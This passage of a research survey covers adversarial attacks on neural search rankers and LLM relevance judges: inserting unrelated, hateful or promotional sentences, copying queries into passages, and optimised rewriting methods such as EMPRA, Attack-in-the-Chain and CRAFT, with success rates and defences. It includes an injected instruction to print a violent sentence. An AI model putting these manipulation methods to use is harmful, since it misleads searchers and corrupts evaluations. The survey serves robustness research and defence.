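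An unrelated sentence inserted at the end usually lowered the passage's rank less than one at the start, and two sentences lowered it more than one. The judges' labels did not follow this pattern. GPT-4o gave the top label to 53.2% of passages with the sentence at the start, but to only about 31% with it in the middle or at the end. Adding a second sentence at the start raised the figure to 55.7%, but that is a difference of 12 passages in 485, so it is safer to treat it as no change. Even that is strange, because MS MARCO passages average 3.5 sentences, so two inserted sentences would make up over a third of the altered passage.

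Larger models were not reliably more resistant. BGE-large did worse than BGE-base, monoT5-large mostly did better than monoT5-base, and GPT-4o gave more top labels than the much smaller Llama. The supervised version of E5 had higher top-five rates than the unsupervised one in every position. Tamber and Lin suggest that noisy search training data may teach models to ignore irrelevant sentences. This seems plausible because web passages that answer a question often contain other material.

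They also inserted potentially hateful sentences from the ToxiGen dataset at the start of passages and compared them with random sentences of similar length. Most rankers placed the hateful versions as high as the random ones or higher. GPT-4o rated the hateful versions lower, giving a 3 to 41.4% of them compared with 63.1% of the random ones. The 63.1% is ten percentage points above the main result, so the length of the inserted sentence seems to matter too.

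A follow-up, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026), used a cleaner design for rankers. It inserted text into passages that human assessors had labelled 3 and counted a success whenever the altered passage outscored the original by any amount. This happened 31.2% of the time with an E5-based retriever and 21.1% with a reranker built on the small model Qwen3-0.6B. In one example, for a query about whether caffeine is a narcotic, a passage about a painkiller containing caffeine scored higher after the insertion of a product advertisement with the promise of "unstoppable momentum".

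Both models usually lowered a passage's score after an unrelated sentence was inserted, as they should have, but they failed to do so in 31% and 21% of cases. If a ranker ignored the extra sentence and its scores varied at random, about half of them would rise. Training on passages with inserted text cut the failure rates to 10.2% and 0.2% without making ordinary ranking worse.

The researchers also tested a reward model, which scores chatbot answers during training. Adding an unrelated sentence to a good answer raised its score only 2.3% of the time. So neural scoring models can learn to penalise stray sentences, but they seem to learn this poorly from ordinary search training.

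### When a 2 is the right label

For the LLM judges, the looser criterion, which counts a label of 2 or 3 as a failure, treats correct labels as errors. A 2 fits a passage with the exact answer and a random sentence well, since that label allows for an answer "hidden amongst extraneous information". With the sentence at the start, GPT-4o labelled 97.9% of passages 2 or 3. The 2s, which made up 44.7% of all passages, are defensible, so the error rate is at most 53.2%.

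The true rate may be lower, since a grader could reasonably judge that a passage with four sentences on the question and one on something else is still dedicated to the question. Whether a 3 is wrong depends on the grading instructions. *UMBRELA* (2024), an open-source reproduction of Bing's relevance judge, has a stricter prompt that allows a 3 only if the passage "only and entirely refers to the topic", and assigns a 2 when there is extra information. Under that prompt, it is clearly wrong to give a 3 to a passage with an unrelated sentence.

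According to *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), human assessors in past TREC Deep Learning assessments gave 6% of passages a 3, the top label, and 13% a 2, so only about a third of the passages with an answer got the top label. Top search results must do better than that average, but 53% still looks high for passages with a random sentence at the front.

The best evidence on what GPT-4o was doing comes from a change Tamber and Lin made to its prompt. They added a rule against giving a score of 3 to any passage with random content that has no meaningful connection to the query. The figures below combine all positions and numbers of inserted sentences.

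| Queries | Prompt | Label of 3 | Label of 2 or 3 | Average distance from human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | Original | 42.5% | 96.6% | 0.56 |
| TREC 2019 | Stricter | 9.8% | 89.5% | 0.64 |
| TREC 2020 | Original | 42.2% | 95.0% | 0.46 |
| TREC 2020 | Stricter | 11.1% | 90.5% | 0.56 |

With an explicit rule in the prompt, most of the 3s became 2s. GPT-4o could apparently detect the stray sentence in most cases, and had given 3s because the original prompt did not clearly rule them out. The remaining 10% or so are harder to explain this way, since the new prompt did rule them out.

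However, the stricter prompt moved GPT-4o's labels further from the human labels on ordinary TREC passages, as the last column shows. Tamber and Lin leave the reason open. Human assessors may tolerate some stray text in passages they label 3, since web passages often contain a little, while GPT-4o marks those passages down under the stricter prompt. If so, even some of the 53.2% would match what a human assessor would have done.

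The choice between a 2 and a 3 often has little effect on a whole system's evaluation. Recall doesn't change, because both labels count as relevant. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) keeps this rule. In the earlier five-passage example, relabelling passage A from 3 to 2 would lower nDCG only from 0.95 to 0.94.

Hateful insertions differ from other unrelated text because a searcher may reasonably not want the passage at all, even if it answers the query well. The relevance scale has no rule for this, but Tamber and Lin's stricter prompt added a label of 0 for passages with harmful content that is irrelevant to the query. With that prompt, the share of passages with hateful insertions that got a 2 or 3 fell from about 78% to 17%. But a passage with a correct answer and a hateful sentence now gets the same label as one about the wrong subject, so the label no longer measures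 relevance alone.

There is little evidence on large models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Tamber and colleagues include one example with GPT 5.1, run at its high reasoning setting. They began a passage about an enlarged heart with a shouted instruction to print a violent sentence, and the model still labelled the passage 3. They consider a 2 or a refusal more appropriate, so they too accept a 2 for a mixed passage. One example can't show how often this happens.

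In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse case on four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, putting one sentence that answers the query at the start of a passage that does not. For "do goldfish grow", the added sentence was about "orange cyprinids" that keep increasing in size, which answers the question without using its words. The judges mostly gave labels of 1 or 2, and rarely a 3.

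Yu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise relevance when the query's words are missing. That is fair for the passages rated 1, since that label is for passages without an answer. But a passage with one obscurely worded answer followed by irrelevant text almost exactly fits the scale's description of a 2.

These judges also gave 45 to 67% of ordinary passages a higher label than the TREC assessors had. Such a judge may give a 3 to a passage with an inserted sentence only because it gives most passages high labels. Testers should therefore have the judge label the unaltered passage too, and report how often the label changed.

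### Sentences written to fit the passage

A random sentence isn't adapted to the passage it goes into, but a language model can write a new sentence for each passage so that it blends in. Parry and colleagues compared the two approaches using promotional text. For the fixed version, they took five sentences that Wikipedia's editors had rejected as promotional, including "Drinkers view Finlandia vodka as a prestigious, reputable and great tasting brand".

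For the fitted version, they gave Llama 2 or GPT-3.5 a passage and the name of the thing to promote, and asked for a promotional sentence using important keywords from the passage. They cut each output to one sentence. They again inserted the sentences into BM25's top 100 passages for each query, whether or not those passages answered it.

The table shows the average number of places a passage lost in the ranking. GPT-3.5 wrote the fitted sentences. ColBERT is a retriever that keeps a separate vector for each word of a passage.

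| Ranker | Fixed, at start | Fitted, at start | Fixed, at end | Fitted, at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| ColBERT | 9.6 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Contriever | 12.3 | 9.9 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| monoT5 | 12.9 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The inserted sentence's position affected the neural rankers more than its fit with the passage. Moving the fixed sentence from the start to the end reduced the drop in rank by about 6 to 8 places, and tailoring the sentence to the passage reduced it by another 1 to 3. Passages still lost places on average in every case, which is consistent with Tamber and Lin's finding that a minority of altered passages outscored their originals.

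Parry and colleagues explain the effect of position by what they call attention bleed-through. A transformer, the kind of neural network in these rankers, computes its representation of each word partly from the other words. They propose that a relevant sentence improves the representation of any irrelevant text after it, which hides some of that text's irrelevance.

To test this, they placed the fixed sentence directly before or after the sentence in the passage closest in meaning to the query. Under monoT5, the passage dropped 9.3 places when the insertion came before that sentence and 5.6 when it came after. This fits the explanation, but an insertion after the key sentence is also further from the start of the passage, so a model that simply gave early text more weight would produce a similar result.

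BM25 has no attention mechanism to exploit, yet fitting the inserted sentence to the passage reduced the drop in rank from 17.0 places to 10.5. The likely cause is that the keywords copied from the passage included words from the query. Length can't be the reason, because the fitted sentences that Parry and colleagues print are longer than the fixed ones. If exact ties are rare, the paper's signed averages also imply that the fixed sentences raised the BM25 scores of fewer than 1% of passages, while GPT-3.5's sentences raised those of about 21%. Some of the apparent benefit of fitting the sentence to the passage therefore comes from ordinary word matching, and the fitted sentences are no longer entirely unrelated to the query.

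Fitting an inserted sentence to its passage can also change the message. In a passage about the Isle of Man, the model recommended Honda motorcycles to riders exploring the island, which works as an advertisement. In a passage about Julia Roberts, it wrote that she enjoys riding Hondas with her brother. This factual claim about Roberts has no support in the prompt beyond the passage and the product name, and it hardly promotes the motorcycles. In a passage about sous vide cooking, the model credited Finlandia vodka with creating "the perfect plastic bag", which makes no sense.

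A sentence inserted into a passage on high blood pressure suggested that vodka may help people relax after a long day of managing the condition. It keeps the promotional message, but it is also dangerous medical advice on the passage's own subject. The correct response to this passage is quite different from that for the Isle of Man passage, but both are averaged together as the same perturbation. When the inserted content varies like this, the tester can't tell how much of a rank change comes from smoother wording and how much from a different message.

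Tamber and Lin make a similar criticism, noting that the model often gave the promotional text a superficial link to the passage and diluted its message. In their 2026 follow-up with Oyarhoseini, they tried a compromise. They gave a model the original passage and a random sentence, and told it to insert the sentence or its core idea "seamlessly, but only superficially" without changing the original text. The model could reword the sentence or add slightly to it.

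This controls the content better than asking for a new advertisement, but "core idea" is loose enough that the message could still be diluted. The researchers made 100 passages this way for every host and another 100 by plain insertion. Their success rates combine the two, so they don't measure the effect of blending alone. Testing that would require adding the same sentence both ways, at the same position in the same passage, and checking that readers get the same message from each version.

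### Unrelated sentences added to the query

The extra sentence can also go into the query. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, had a language model add a sentence from an unrelated field, such as marine biology or Norse mythology, to the end of queries. One example is "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" followed by "The mantis shrimp has 16 types of photoreceptors in its eyes." The added sentence was not allowed to state or imply the answer.

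The correct ranking is easier to define when the unrelated sentence is in the query than when it is in a passage. Someone who asks who painted the Mona Lisa and adds a sentence about the photoreceptors of mantis shrimp still wants to know who painted it, so the existing relevance labels should still apply and the ranking should stay the same. But BM25 gives large weights to rare words such as "mantis" and "photoreceptors", so it could rank a passage about shrimp above one about Leonardo da Vinci. With an embedding retriever, the extra sentence can move the query's vector closer to those of passages about marine biology.

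Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to build a test set of 3,610 altered queries from Natural Questions. Only a third of the queries contain an unrelated sentence. The others contain false beliefs, such as a question about Apple's chief executive that assumes Steve Jobs still runs the company. Qwen3-8B then answered the queries using the retrieved passages. In the main results, which combine all three kinds of change, the accuracy of these answers fell from 32.4% to 28.0% with BM25 and from 45.8% to 39.5% with Contriever.

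The unrelated sentences probably caused less than their share of this damage. Liu and colleagues note that these sentences often fail to bring up strong misleading passages, so even an ordinary reranker can keep the right passage in first place. Results for their own reranker also suggest this. Its accuracy on altered queries was 52.6% overall, 50.2% on those with a false belief about an entity, and 53.5% on those with a false claim about the topic. If the three groups are equal in size, its accuracy on queries with an unrelated sentence was about 54%, almost the same as its 53.9% on unaltered queries. However, this reranker was trained on queries with unrelated sentences, so an ordinary one may not do as well.

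## Inserting the query into passages that do not answer it

In query insertion, the tester adds the user's query to a passage that doesn't answer it. A passage about steam trams still doesn't answer "tablespoon in cup" after those words are copied into it, so its relevance label should stay at 0. The expected label is less clear when a stray sentence is added to a good answer, because a 2 and a 3 can both be reasonable. If the passage is already close to the topic, such as the one about washing mugs, a grader might defend a 1. A 2 or a 3 is wrong for either passage, because both labels require some answer.

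### What goes in, and what it goes into

The tester can insert the query whole or scatter its words through the passage so that they no longer form a question. The passage can be random words or a real text that assessors have graded as non-relevant. Random words certainly do not contain an answer, but nobody publishes pages like that. Real text avoids this problem, though a passage that a search system returned for the query is probably on a related subject.

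BM25 only counts matches, so it can't distinguish a whole query from scattered words. The figures here assume that the tram passage has 58 words, the MS MARCO average, and leave out "in", which is too common to carry much weight. With one copy of the query, "tablespoon" and "cup" each add 0.98w to the score, compared with the 1.58w calculated earlier for passage A, which has the right answer. Three copies raise the tram passage to 1.52w per word, and four raise it to 1.63w, which puts it ahead of passage A.

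### Nine models as judges

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of insertion in both kinds of passage. It used nine LLMs from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI as judges, each with three prompts. The basic prompt gave the 0-to-3 scale and asked for a number. The rationale prompt asked for an explanation first, and the utility prompt told the model to imagine writing a report and to consider what the searcher wanted.

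The researchers made one nonsense passage for each of the 53 queries from TREC 2021 by drawing 100 words at random from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English from the 1960s. For the real passages, they took 50 that both the human assessors and the model under test had labelled non-relevant, with a separate sample for each combination of model and prompt. Any later rise in the label should then come from the insertion.

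They summarised the results as mean absolute error, the average distance between a judge's labels and the correct ones. The correct label here is always 0, so the error is the average label. For example, labels of 0, 0, 1 and 3 give an error of 1.0.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave the top label to about 26% of the nonsense passages that contained the whole query, or roughly 14 of the 53. It made this error less often when the query's words were scattered through the passage, and less often with the other two prompts for either kind of insertion. Insertions raised GPT-4's labels more often in real passages, but usually only to 1. Most of the nine models were susceptible to some degree, and their errors were generally larger on real passages than on nonsense. GPT-4o was highly resistant, particularly on nonsense.

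The larger errors on real passages are weaker evidence than they look, since a score of 1 is sometimes defensible for those passages. Mean absolute error also does not show how serious individual mistakes are. If every passage should score 0, a judge that gives them all a 1 has the same error as one that gives a third of them a 3 and the rest a 0, but only the second would label many passages in a test collection as answers when they are not.

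Alaofi and colleagues also tried starting each passage with a sentence claiming that it was dedicated to the query and had the exact answer. All the larger models except Cohere's Command-R+ still gave every nonsense passage a 0. So copying the query into a passage could mislead GPT-4, but this false claim of relevance did not.

### How good agreement hid the problem

GPT-4 had looked like a reasonable judge by the usual standard, which is agreement with human labels. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

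κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on whether a passage was relevant (a label of 2 or 3) for 73% of passages. It called 53% of them relevant and people called 33% relevant, so chance would produce 49% agreement, and kappa is about 0.47. With the rationale prompt, agreement was 78% and kappa was about 0.50. The two prompts look almost equally good on these measures, and agreement with either is comparable to what earlier studies found between pairs of human judges. However, copying the query into a passage misled GPT-4 much more easily with the basic prompt than with the rationale prompt.

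The passages used to measure agreement explain this. Each was among the top ten results of at least one of seven search systems, so most contained many of the query's words and none were nonsense. A judge that relies partly on matching words will often be right about such passages. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 74% for those it correctly called relevant and 69% for those it correctly rejected. Across all 27 combinations of model and prompt, better agreement went with smaller errors on inserted queries (the correlation between kappa and the error was −0.68), but it accounts for less than half of the variation in those errors.

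The standard check on machine labels is still their agreement with human labels. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) released 42 sets of machine labels from eight teams. They compared these with human labels using kappa and a similar measure, and checked whether machine and human labels ranked search systems in the same order. They mention the problem of inserted queries, but neither comparison would detect it.

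*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) disputes the role of query words. It examined non-relevant articles that Llama-3.1-8B had called relevant and found no strong link between these mistakes and the articles' BM25 scores. But the articles all came from the top 100 of a ranking, where query words are probably common, and the model made so many false positives that word matching could explain little about which articles it got wrong. Inserting the query into a fixed passage tests more directly whether the words cause the error.

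### Repeated queries and ranking models

Tamber and Lin tested query insertion on the same retrievers, rerankers and judges as in their sentence tests. They inserted the query one, two or three times into real and scrambled passages. The real passages were chosen at random from MS MARCO, so they were usually unrelated to the query. The scrambled passages were strings of random words of the same length. In a separate keyword version, they left out common words such as "in" from the query and inserted the remaining words together rather than scattering them.

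The table shows the percentage of altered passages that ranked first or, for the two judges, received a label of 3. The inserted text was at the start of the passage.

| Model | Query in real passage, 1 copy | 3 copies | Query in scrambled passage, 1 copy | 3 copies | Keywords in scrambled passage, 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 0.4 | 17.5 | 2.3 | 43.5 | 18.4 |
| E5, supervised | 0.0 | 20.4 | 0.4 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
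| E5, unsupervised | 6.8 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 47.8 | 18.4 |
| MiniLM | 13.0 | 24.7 | 8.9 | 20.2 | 12.6 |
| monoT5-large | 4.5 | 27.2 | 16.7 | 39.0 | 20.2 |
| RankT5 | 1.9 | 15.7 | 4.5 | 23.3 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (judge) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Ranking the altered passage first is clearly an error here, because every query had at least one passage that assessors had graded as relevant. The retrievers' errors are especially striking because they ranked the altered passage above every other passage in the collection, not just above 100 candidates.

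Repeating the query had a large effect on every retriever and reranker. An MS MARCO query averages about six words, so one copy makes up roughly 9% of an otherwise average passage and three copies make up 24%. An embedding retriever represents the whole text as one vector, so it's unsurprising that a larger share of query words brings that vector closer to the query's. Except with MiniLM, scrambled passages usually did better than real ones, perhaps because they have no subject of their own to compete with the query.

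Most of these models were easiest to mislead with the query at the start of the passage. With monoT5-base, a real passage with one copy of the query inserted ranked first 7.6% of the time when the copy was at the start, and never when it was at the end. *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (2023) attributes this to the extra weight that transformer rankers give to early text. The unsupervised E5 model was easier to mislead with the query at the end (22.1%) than at the start (6.8%).

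When the query is a statement, it is less clear how a ranker should score a passage that contains it. Tamber and Lin also used SciFact and CLIMATE-FEVER, where the queries are claims to be checked. A passage with the claim pasted in at least asserts it, so it is somewhat reasonable for a ranker to treat the passage as relevant. When the query was inserted once into a random passage, monoT5-large ranked that passage first 85.2% of the time on SciFact and 98.9% on CLIMATE-FEVER, compared with under 5% on the TREC queries. But the rate was also 74.6% on FiQA, a set of financial questions, so the use of claims can't fully explain the high rates.

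### Why the two studies differ on judges

GPT-4 gave a quarter of the nonsense passages a top label, while GPT-4o gave almost none. Tamber and Lin used the basic prompt from the earlier study, the one under which GPT-4 did worst, so the main difference is the model rather than the prompt. Alaofi and colleagues had also found a slightly older version of GPT-4o resistant.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the passages and the scoring. Search systems had returned Alaofi and colleagues' real passages for the query, while Tamber and Lin chose theirs at random. If a judge raises a slightly off-topic passage from 0 to 1, the change adds to Alaofi and colleagues' mean absolute error, but Tamber and Lin counted only labels of 2 or 3 as successes.

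Adding the query to a passage still affects GPT-4o's label when the passage contains something relevant. Tamber and Lin put the query at the start of passages that GPT-4o had labelled 2, and 46.0% of them rose to 3, while about 6% fell below 2. Some of the rises may be reasonable, because a passage can get a 2 for being unclear, and a bare "16" is clearer under the heading "tablespoon in cup". But a passage can also get a 2 for containing extraneous material, and adding a heading shouldn't fix that.

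Llama 3.1, the smaller judge, gave a 2 or 3 to 22.3% of the scrambled passages when the keywords came at the end, but rarely did so when they came at the start or in the middle. A tester who tried only one position could easily have missed this weakness.

### Newer judges

Results on more recent models are mixed. Besides the sentence about orange cyprinids, Yu and colleagues tried inserting two texts that do not answer the query into passages that both people and the model had labelled non-relevant. One was the query itself, "do goldfish grow". The other was a neutral sentence that mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping. The neutral sentence separates the words from the question more cleanly than scattering the words does, because it is grammatical and its content is known.

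Inserting the whole query led Gemma-3-4B to label most of the passages 3, while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were fairly resistant. The neutral sentence also raised Gemma's labels, but by less, and left most of Qwen's at 0.

Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, tested two larger open models on TREC 2022 passages. They measured the false-positive rate, which is how often a model rates a passage as more relevant than people do. Inserting the query in English raised this rate from 22% to 27% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. The paper's text gives slightly lower starting rates, 19% and 23%, so the true increases may be larger.

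They also inserted the query in seven other languages. In Vietnamese, the rates were 31% and 36%. A Vietnamese translation shares few words with the English query, so these judges can't simply be matching strings. They apparently respond to the question's meaning, even though the passage doesn't answer it.

A defence that uses a language model to find and delete inserted instructions mostly missed inserted queries. When told to look for them, it removed nearly all the direct copies but missed some queries that GPT-OSS-20B had reworded. The filter also sometimes deleted legitimate text.

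### A single word

Karmakar and colleagues reduce the insertion to one word. They represent each word of the query as a vector, average the vectors, and choose the vocabulary word whose vector is closest to that average. This word, which they call the query center, need not appear in the query. For "tablespoon in cup", it could conceivably be "teaspoon".

They tried three ways of placing the word in passages from BM25's top 100. The simplest puts it at the start. Another replaces the most similar word in the passage with it. The third needs access to the ranker's internals. It calculates how strongly each position affects the ranking, tries the word at the 20 most influential positions, and keeps the version with the highest score.

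On the 2019 queries, putting the word at the start raised the rank of 56.6% of passages with a BERT reranker and 57.5% with monoT5, with average gains of 8.2 and 9.2 places. Replacement had less effect. The guided search raised 91.0% of passages with BERT, compared with the 65.2% mentioned earlier for monoT5, so knowing the ranker's internals helped much more against BERT.

These success rates need to be compared with the rate for an unrelated word, since random changes in score alone could raise close to half the passages. The study doesn't include that comparison. The average gains are better evidence because random changes should roughly cancel out. The guided search also gets 20 attempts, and the best of 20 would often raise a passage even with a harmless word. Some of these passages do answer the query, so a higher rank isn't always a mistake, unlike in the nonsense tests.

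### Copying the query as a baseline

Copying the query into a passage takes one line of code and no language model. Anyone can reproduce the altered text exactly, and it has no machine-written style that could affect the ranking. This makes copying a natural baseline for more complex attacks, such as having a model write a sentence that connects the passage to the query.

*EMPRA* (2024) includes this comparison, testing attacks on the MiniLM reranker with passages that started in places 51 to 100 and with the five lowest-ranked of about 1,000 candidates. IDEM, from *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations*, chooses among 500 short sentences written by a model. EMPRA, the paper's own method, shifts the meaning of the passage's sentences towards the query. Both can select their text using either a general ranker or an imitation of the target ranker, trained on the target's results for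 6,837 queries. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so a lower figure suggests more fluent writing. The original passages in places 51 to 100 averaged 37.3.

| Method | Places 51–100, moved into top ten (%) | Last five, moved into top ten (%) | Perplexity, places 51–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query copied to the start | 86.9 | 47.8 | 45.4 |
| Rewrite by GPT-4 | 65.0 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
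| IDEM, general ranker | 65.3 | 29.1 | 37.7 |
| EMPRA, general ranker | 74.3 | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| IDEM, imitation of target | 87.4 | 54.3 | 36.4 |
| EMPRA, imitation of target | 95.6 | 64.9 | 34.4 |

GPT-4 was told to make the passage rank highly while keeping its content, and it did much worse than copying the query. The two specialised methods beat copying only when they had an imitation of the target, and IDEM barely did so on the easier passages. Without the first row for comparison, a reader might credit GPT-4's 65.0% to skilful writing.

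The argument for the more demanding methods is that a copied query is easy to spot, and Tamber and Lin's results support this. Across seven datasets, a classifier they trained on altered passages missed at most 2.2% of those with inserted queries and flagged between 0.3% and 3.2% of ordinary passages. A cruder filter that removed every passage containing the exact query would remove more legitimate passages, because many legitimate pages include a common question above its answer.

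An attack that ranks slightly lower than the copy may therefore still be worth studying if it is much harder to detect, but readers need both its ranking and detection figures to judge that. *Led to Mislead* (2026) trains models with 32 and 70 billion parameters to write sentences for insertion. It compares them with six earlier attacks, including IDEM and EMPRA, but not with a plain copy of the query. Its better model moved 44.5% of MS MARCO passages ranked 51st to 100th into MiniLM's top ten.

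The 86.9% for copied queries can't be fairly compared with the results in *Led to Mislead*, because that paper's test queries were probably harder. Of its 200 test queries, 125 had produced no examples strong enough for the training set, and EMPRA scored only 43.5% on the full 200. The paper also doesn't allow the inserted sentence to contain the query, so copying the query would not qualify as a rival method. Testing it on the same passages would still have shown how much ranking power the attack loses by trying to avoid detection, with almost no extra work.

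## Writing sentences that raise a document's rank

Copying the query into a passage raises its rank effectively but is easy to spot. Several teams have tried to get a similar rise by adding a sentence that reads naturally and stays on topic without answering the query. As with a copied query, the addition doesn't make the passage a better answer, so the passage shouldn't overtake ones that do answer the query. But the newer attacks choose their sentences by trial and error, so their success rates don't show how often an arbitrary sentence of this kind would work.

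### A writer and a ranker in a loop

Khosrojerdi, Bigdeli and colleagues built a large collection of altered passages by connecting two models in a loop (*Datasets for Supervised Adversarial Attacks on Neural Rankers*, 2025). The language model Qwen3-32B did the writing, and the target ranker was a version of MiniLM, the reranker that IDEM and EMPRA also attacked.

The writer receives the query, the passage to promote and the five passages that MiniLM ranks highest for that query. It proposes several sentences. A program inserts each one at the start or end of the passage or between its sentences, and MiniLM scores the result. If a version reaches the top ten, the search stops. Otherwise, the program gives the writer the sentences that worked best as examples for writing new ones. This continues for up to five rounds. The writer's parameters never change, so any improvement comes from the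 examples in its prompt.

In an example from *Led to Mislead*, by the same six researchers, a passage about the business expenses of someone who works for a religious congregation ranked 72nd for the query "learn how to fill out income tax return". A different writing model, based on Llama and trained on successful sentences from the loop, added an opening sentence saying that filling out a return "involves carefully reviewing each section for accuracy". The sentence repeats much of the query and tells the reader almost nothing, but the passage rose to fourth place.

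The researchers also required each sentence to be coherent and not to answer the query. To check coherence, they required at least five key terms, or close equivalents, from the query and the top-ranked passages. This measures how close a sentence is to the query's topic, not whether it fits the surrounding text. The trained writer once put a sentence about the length of a day on Venus into a passage about processing times at disability offices. The rule against answering the query is also hard to enforce. For "what is oxycodone", the trained writer's sentence called it a prescribed opioid, which does answer the query.

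### What each attack changes

Other attacks differ in how much text they change and how much they depend on the target ranker. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edits the document's own words. *Few-Shot Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models*, a draft of *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025), describes few-shot prompting, in which a model is given a few examples and writes a whole new document. CRAFT, the method in *Led to Mislead*, trains a writing model on sentences that succeeded earlier.

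| Attack | What it changes | What it needs from the target ranker |
|---|---|---|
| IDEM | Adds a sentence of at most 12 words | Nothing, or rankings for training an imitation |
| EMPRA | Adds about 30 tokens | Its top result for the query, and optionally rankings for training an imitation |
| Attack-in-the-Chain | Edits the text, with a budget of 25 words | New rankings in each of five rounds |
| Few-shot prompting | Writes a new document | Nothing |
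| CRAFT | Adds a sentence of about 20 tokens | Rankings during training and when choosing the final sentence |

IDEM uses BART, an early language model, to fill a gap between the query and the passage, so the new sentence tends to connect the two. This step does not optimize for rank. IDEM uses a ranker only afterwards, when it chooses a sentence and its position by combining a relevance score with a score for how naturally the text continues.

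EMPRA turns each sentence of the passage into a vector and moves the vector in 25 steps towards the query, the top-ranked passage or a sentence from that passage. It keeps the steps small to preserve some of the original meaning. Another model then turns the final vector back into words.

*Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* tested whether people noticed such insertions by having computer science students label 32 passages per method as normal or attacked, with two students judging each passage. The students labeled 69% of the unaltered passages normal, compared with 36% of those with a copied query. For IDEM, the figure was 78% when it selected from 100 candidates and 64% when it selected from 500. The sample is too small to distinguish IDEM's passages from the unaltered ones, but large enough to show that a copied query is much more noticeable.

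Attack-in-the-Chain works through higher-ranked documents that serve as models, which its paper calls anchors. GPT-3.5 chooses several anchors and edits the document to resemble each in turn, and the version that ranks highest goes on to the next round. A formula sets the number of words to change:

25 × (current rank − anchor's rank) / original rank

For example, if a document starts in 98th place and the anchor is in 49th, the model may change 12 or 13 words. If the document reaches 49th and the next anchor is in 10th, the model may change about ten more. The edits therefore get smaller as the document climbs.

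Against a BERT reranker, this method moved 94.9% of documents from places 30 to 60 into the top ten, and 39.1% of those from the last five places out of 100. Replacing words with query terms at a random position did so for 84.3% and 23.6%. The method's advantage over word-stuffing is therefore modest for the easier, higher-ranked documents, but Liu and colleagues also found that human judges almost always noticed the stuffing and usually missed the model's edits.

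Editing the original text can change its claims. In one example, for a query about medication for tension headaches, the original document attributed headaches to overactive structures in the head or problems with them. The edited version listed "strain or pressure" as a cause alongside overactivity, and it rose from 98th place to second. The new claim fits the query better, so part of the rise may be justified.

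With few-shot prompting, the model saw three harmful documents that people had written on other health topics, then wrote one for a new question, such as whether a vaccine against pneumonia prevents COVID-19. It received no feedback from a ranker. Across four rankers, its documents outranked an average of about 93% of the accurate and helpful documents. This is a different measure from reaching the top ten, because each test list held only the new document and at most ten helpful and ten harmful ones.

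The examples added little to rank, since a plain instruction to argue the false position raised it about as much. They mainly helped the documents pass GPT-4o's check for adversarial content. On the 2021 topics, 94.3% of the documents written with examples passed, compared with 83.4% of those written with the plain instruction.

GPT-4o also judged whether each document took the intended false position. On the 2020 topics, with examples, only 67.9% of the documents GPT-4o wrote did so, and 31.1% of those a smaller DeepSeek model wrote. Some of the others may be accurate, and ranking an accurate document first is not an error. The 93% figure therefore probably overstates how often false information outranked true information.

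### CRAFT on its target and on other rankers

CRAFT uses the loop to collect successful sentences, then trains two other writers to produce similar ones, one based on Llama and one from the Qwen family. A further stage of training uses pairs of sentences for the same passage. One is the sentence that achieved the best rank within the top ten, and the other is the best one that fell short. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

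−log σ(β × (log p₊ − log p₋))

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the writer gives to the successful and unsuccessful sentences, σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is a constant. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 if the two sentences are equally likely and 0.22 if the successful one is four times as likely. On the MS MARCO test queries, the Llama-based writer moved 25.6% of the easier passages into the top ten before this stage and 44.5% after it.

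In the test procedure of *Led to Mislead*, the trained writer produces several sentences, the target ranker scores each one in every position, and the program keeps the best version. The results below therefore depend on access to the target ranker, although the paper describes the trained writer as "requiring no further access to the target system".

The table gives the percentage of passages that reached the top ten. The easier passages started at ranks 51 to 100, and the harder ones started in the bottom five of about 1,000.

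| Test queries | Passages | CRAFT (Llama) | EMPRA | Attack-in-the-Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Easier | 44.5 | 43.5 | 34.5 |
| MS MARCO | Harder | 22.2 | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| TREC 2019 | Easier | 79.5 | 78.7 | 64.8 |
| TREC 2019 | Harder | 56.9 | 44.2 | 35.0 |
| TREC 2020 | Easier | 79.7 | 78.3 | 63.1 |
| TREC 2020 | Harder | 53.8 | 44.6 | 35.4 |

CRAFT was barely ahead of EMPRA on the easier passages but clearly ahead on the harder ones. All three attacks did much worse on the MS MARCO queries, probably because that test set includes all 125 queries for which the loop had produced no strong examples. Those queries make up 62.5% of the test set but only 12.5% of the original 1,000.

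The researchers also tried the attack on four other rankers. DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA are the same general type of reranker as MiniLM and were trained on the same MS MARCO data. Qwen3-Embedding compares vectors, and RankZephyr is a 7-billion-parameter language model that reads and reorders 20 passages at a time. The figures are again the percentage in the top ten, for the Llama-based writer.

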